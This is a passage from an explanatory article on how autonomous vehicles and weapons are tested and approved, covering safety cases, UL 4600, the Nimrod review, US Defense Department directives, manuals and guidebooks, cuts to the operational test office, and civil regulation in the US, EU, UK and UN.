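Engineers call such an objection a *defeater*. The firm could answer it by limiting the load or by making the robot wait for a longer gap when it is heavily loaded. Running another 5,000 crossings with small parcels would add evidence without answering the objection. The main benefit of writing the case down is that people can see the assumption about speed and challenge it.

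The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends this structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and tells authors to record defeaters and their answers. It also recommends starting the case during development, when finding a weak claim can still lead to a design change.

### UL 4600

The best-known standard that requires such a case for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman was its main author. The maker must write a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, that addresses the standard's long lists of hazards, faults and situations. The maker can exclude many of these items by giving a reason why they don't apply. The standard sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. An independent assessor checks whether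 the case covers what the standard requires and whether its arguments are coherent.

UL 4600 lets a maker argue for the safety of any design, which suits a field where nobody knows the right test. A rule that required a particular lidar or braking trial would soon be out of date. But each maker chooses its own definition of "acceptably safe", so two makers can both conform to UL 4600 with very different levels of safety.

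The truck company Aurora uses a case of this kind. Its framework, published in 2021, has five main claims supporting the statement that its trucks are acceptably safe for public roads. In April 2025 it declared the case for its first Texas route complete and began driving there with nobody on board. Texas did not require a state permit at the time, so Aurora both wrote the case and decided that it was good enough. A few weeks later the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts, and Aurora agreed.

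### Arguing towards a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that an engineer assigned to write a case for safety will look for evidence of safety. She argued that safety engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, because people tend to overlook evidence against a conclusion they set out to support.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the type the year before, but it missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and over 30 per cent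 unclassified.

A second company, QinetiQ, was supposed to check the work independently, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports properly. To counter the authors' bias, an assessor needs time, expertise and some reason to look for problems, as well as independence.

Other remedies change what authors must produce. Haddon-Cave wanted them to write "risk cases", so that at least the title would draw attention to what could go wrong. In 2020 Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0. Authors must search for defeaters, and may claim confidence only when no remaining doubt could change the decision. This would probably have caught the problem with the heavy robot, since "what if it moves more slowly?" is easy to think of. The method works less well for doubts that nobody on the team can imagine.

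UL 4600 therefore also requires the maker to keep checking the claims while the system is in service. The robot's makers could record every crossing that takes longer than 6 seconds. They would then learn on the first cold morning that a sub-claim was false, probably before anyone was hurt. A recall also indicates that a claim was false, but much later.

Some researchers have tried to calculate a single figure for confidence in a whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen such methods in 2017 and found that each could give implausible results. For example, strong evidence for one claim could hide a lack of evidence for another. An official who receives a case with a confidence figure of, say, 97 per cent should probably ignore it and read the case's assumptions instead.

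In 2015 the Department of Defense noted another weakness. Many regulations list tests that would have caught past failures in similar machines, and rest on the unstated assumption that passing them shows a new machine is fit for use. A new kind of autonomous system may have no similar predecessor, in which case passing those tests is only weak evidence that it is fit for use.

### Directive 3000.09

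The department's highest rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Such a weapon needs two approvals from senior officials, one before formal development and one before it enters service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden attack. This category seems to cover the Patriot. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews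 when the military need is urgent.

The directive's test rules, reprinted in the Department of Defense's September guidebook, require testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. Under these rules, change after fielding is normal. If new software adds an operating state, such as searching or tracking, testers have to examine that state. If it changes how the weapon moves between states, they may have to test the whole weapon again.

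This works well for software with few modes. But retraining a neural network can change which vehicles a weapon mistakes for tanks without adding a mode or changing how the software switches between modes. The directive partly covers this case because it requires checking that critical safety features still work after any change, but the reliability of that check depends on the tests used.

The directive's rules require "rigorous" verification, "realistic" tests and "sufficient confidence", but give no figure for any of them. The directive therefore specifies who must be persuaded and leaves them to judge how much evidence is enough.

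### The manual of December 2024

Detailed rules for the final trials came much later, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Its most useful rule requires testers to hold back an independent set of test pictures that the developers never see, including some situations unlike those in the training data. Developers may see the pictures they use to train and tune a network, and they share one other set of test pictures with the testers.

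Sharing everything would be a mistake, as a small calculation shows. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a network, each of which really labels 90 per cent of pictures correctly, and try them all on the same 100 pictures. Chance alone moves each score by about 3 points either way, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 95 per cent. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they overstate its accuracy, which is still 90 per cent on new pictures. The hidden set avoids this, as long as the testers don't reveal so many scores that developers start choosing versions by them.

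The manual also covers how people and machines work together, which the 2015 goals left out. Testers now have to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and react in time to unexpected behaviour. After the system enters service, the programme needs criteria for when to run new tests, and testers have to help detect changes in the incoming data.

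The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, because the procedures for it are the most mature. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until procedures for them mature. This leaves out the software that most needs new methods, including any language model that plans a drone's mission.

### The two guidebooks of 2025

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The number of states is one reason. In addition, a tiny change in the input can change a model's output, the output depends in complex ways on the training data, and developers change the system so often that old results may not apply. The department responds by bringing testers in earlier,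 adding mathematical proof to physical tests, making requirements testable and using early results to decide how troops should use the system.

The September guidebook deals with whole machines. The office that produced it had been working on the subject for more than ten years, and the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* lists workshops it sponsored in 2015, 2019 and 2022. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The guidebook describes 15 challenges and 29 methods. This is how they line up with the challenges and goals of 2015:

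| 2015 report | Closest entries in September 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge: state-space explosion | Test coverage; black-box components; dynamic learning | Size, opacity and learning are now separate problems |
| Challenge: unpredictable environments | Mission evolution; exploitable vulnerabilities | Adds new uses for old machines, and enemies who feed them false data |
| Challenge: emergent behaviour | Integration and interoperability | No longer has an entry of its own |
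| Challenge: human-machine communication | Human-autonomy teaming | Adds workload, shared authority and bystanders |
| Goal: precise requirements | Requirements and specifications; operational modelling | Testers should help write the requirements |
| Goal: evidence from design | Formal verification; code isolation | Proof is one method among many |
| Goal: cumulative evidence | Testing as a continuum; the end-to-end process | Now organises everything else |
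| Goal: run-time recovery | Runtime assurance | A validated monitor lowers the evidence needed for certification |
| Goal: assurance arguments | Assurance cases | Now the place where all the evidence meets |

Most of the 2015 report's diagnosis still applies. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It also cites the report for the principle that testers should take part from the first requirements onwards.

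The additions mostly concern people, equipment and data. Test staff who know weapons often don't know AI, and AI specialists rarely know military testing. Opponents hide how their forces behave, so nobody has realistic data on them. Contractors may refuse to share data they consider proprietary, so government testers can't check a network's training. The 2015 paper gave much less attention to such obstacles, none of which better mathematics will remove.

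Requirements remain a problem. For example, engineers who aren't specialists in autonomy may write that a robot arm shall not touch objects and also that it shall grasp a tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit something that isn't on the list. If they delete the rule as untestable, the designer doesn't know what the arm is supposed to do.

Testers have to repeat part of their work when an autonomous system is given a mission that wasn't in the plan, a change known as mission evolution. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for buildings and other fixed targets, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Soldiers will find new uses for autonomous machines too. For example, a drone that navigates by satellite in a small conflict may have to fly in a larger one where the enemy jams the signals. Trained crews could judge whether the bomb's new use was working,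 but with a drone much of that judgement falls to testers.

The recommended process starts with huge numbers of cheap simulated tests on single components. Testers then drop the cases in which the component always succeeds or always fails, because repeating them would reveal little, and run their expensive field trials near the boundary between success and failure. If a field trial contradicts the simulation, they repair the model and run the simulated tests again. They then add components until they are testing the whole machine. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it can miss a failure far from any boundary that the simulation revealed.

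Officials can also approve a system one task at a time, much as they would a trainee pilot. This is called *task-based certification*. The delivery robot might qualify first for quiet streets in dry weather and later for busy ones. But human trainees carry a lot of common sense from one task to the next, while a machine that has mastered five tasks may have learned little that helps with the sixth.

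A chart in the guidebook marks which methods help with which challenges. Live tests combined with simulation get 14 of the 15 possible marks, assurance cases 13 and runtime assurance 12. Formal verification, which had a central place in 2015, gets only 4. The marks are weak evidence of a method's value because they show only that it helps, not how much. Formal verification may help more with its four challenges than another method does with ten.

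The guidebook contains no measurements of how many faults each method finds or what it costs. It lists tools for human performance standards as still in development, and the department does not claim that the methods are sufficient. The 2015 research goals have become recommended practice without much published evidence on which of them work best. Limited funding may be one reason. In a 2018 briefing, the Autonomy CoI, which had set up the 2015 working group, put that year's spending on autonomy research at about $520 million but described dedicated research on testing as an area of low investment.

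### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the December 2024 manual, advises the Secretary of Defense and reports to Congress. Congress created the post in 1983 because the armed services had been judging the weapons they wanted to buy. The services still run the trials, but for programmes on an oversight list the director must approve the test plans and gives an independent opinion of the results.

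In late May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The oversight list then fell from 265 programmes to 173.

On these figures, the number of programmes fell by 35 per cent and the staff by 51 per cent. Each person now follows about 3.8 programmes, up from 2.8, and no longer has the help of the contractors who did much of the technical analysis. A programme that leaves the list is still tested, but the service that wants the weapon has more control over how hard the test is.

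In July 2026 the department withdrew the office's annual test reports, which had been the main public source on whether major American weapons worked in realistic trials. Secrecy has some justification, because an enemy could use a list of a drone's weaknesses. But the office had published unclassified versions for decades, and without them outsiders can't tell whether the smaller office is finding fewer problems because the weapons have fewer.

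The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, made a different criticism of the department's test policies in December 2025. It found that they did not fully reflect the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and make heavy use of digital models. The September guidebook recommends much the same, but programme managers can ignore its advice.

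### The case for speed

The argument for moving faster predates these cuts. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) concluded that the department "must accelerate its exploitation of autonomy", both for its military value and because opponents could buy much of the same technology commercially. The board wanted new ways of testing as part of that acceleration. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the argument, because both sides alter their drones within weeks to get around new jamming. A drone that spends two years in trials may be useless by the time it is fielded, even if it has been thoroughly tested.

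Delay can also lead directly to more deaths. Suppose mines kill 24 supply drivers a year, and autonomous lorries would prevent 20 of those deaths but cause 4 others through their own faults. Using the lorries now would save a net 16 lives a year, so waiting another six months for more testing would mean 8 more deaths. If the testing halved the deaths from faults, it would save 2 lives a year afterwards and take four years to make up for the delay.

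This is a good argument, and people who demand more testing often ignore it. But it depends on knowing that the faults would kill 4 people a year. If the real number is 30, the lorries kill more people than they save, and the only ways to find that out are in a trial or on the road. The first months of testing are therefore far more valuable than the last, which favours a short, demanding trial over a long one or none.

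Critics of the cuts, including Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. The Department of Defense's own September guidebook gives them some support. In it, the department warns that a "fail fast" culture can produce fragile machines that fail in ways that compromise safety. It also expects some systems to be updated weekly or even daily, and testing to continue for as long as they are in service.

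Frequent updates need more evaluation in total, even if each round is shorter. Automation can do some of that work, and code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest, lets testers check minor changes lightly. Neither replaces an evaluator with no stake in the result. The need for speed seems a strong reason to test earlier and drop duplicate paperwork, but a much weaker reason to halve the independent staff. A 2015 GAO review found that fewer than one in ten of the programmes the office oversaw had had a significant dispute with it since 2010, so the office was probably not the main cause of delay.

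### How civil regulators decide

No American regulator approves the design of an ordinary car before it goes on sale. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover things like brakes and seat belts but not how well driving software makes decisions. Federal officials can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, so the maker is often the first to decide to use the system, as Aurora was.

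States can add their own conditions. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public service. Draft rules from April 2025 would have required a safety case and at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a car could move to the next. The state adopted a version of these rules a year later. By the 3/λ rule, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that a car fails less than about once in 17,000 miles. The human drivers in Waymo's benchmark had a crash with a serious injury or death about once in 5 million miles. The mileage requirement can weed out very bad systems, but the safety case has to provide the rest of the evidence that a car is safe.

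European countries use *type approval*, in which an authority must approve a design before anyone sells it. Since 2022 the European Union has had rules for approving fully driverless vehicles, at first for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The authority audits how the maker manages safety, examines its documents and runs its own tests, and the maker has to report problems in service. The rules include a suggested target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing by driving that a vehicle meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death. At 40 km/h, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars had gone by June 2026. Nobody can confirm before approval that a vehicle meets the target, so the regulators too depend on an argument that it is safe.

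Britain defines its safety standard in words. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. A company must accept legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

The United Nations has the widest reach because many countries recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. Its Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers only automated lane-keeping. In January 2026 a UN working party approved two drafts for automated driving in general and sent them to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote planned for June. One draft was for countries that use type approval, and the other was for members of a separate 1998 agreement, which include the United States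 and China.

Both drafts combine a safety case with an audit of the maker's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. A traditional car regulation might instead specify a braking distance and a way to measure it. The drafts are closer to the September guidebook, so civil and military officials have arrived at much the same kinds of evidence.

Military and civil approval differ in who judges the evidence. In the military, one department buys, tests, approves and uses the weapon, and its commanders can accept a risk because losing a battle would be worse. An independent evaluator inside the department is therefore especially valuable. A civil authority has no delivery date to meet, and the pedestrians it protects have not agreed to take part in a trial.

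Outsiders can also check civil evidence more easily, at least in the United States, as the insurers' study of Waymo's crashes showed. Makers still keep most of their safety cases confidential, so outsiders can examine the results but rarely the argument for putting the cars on the road.
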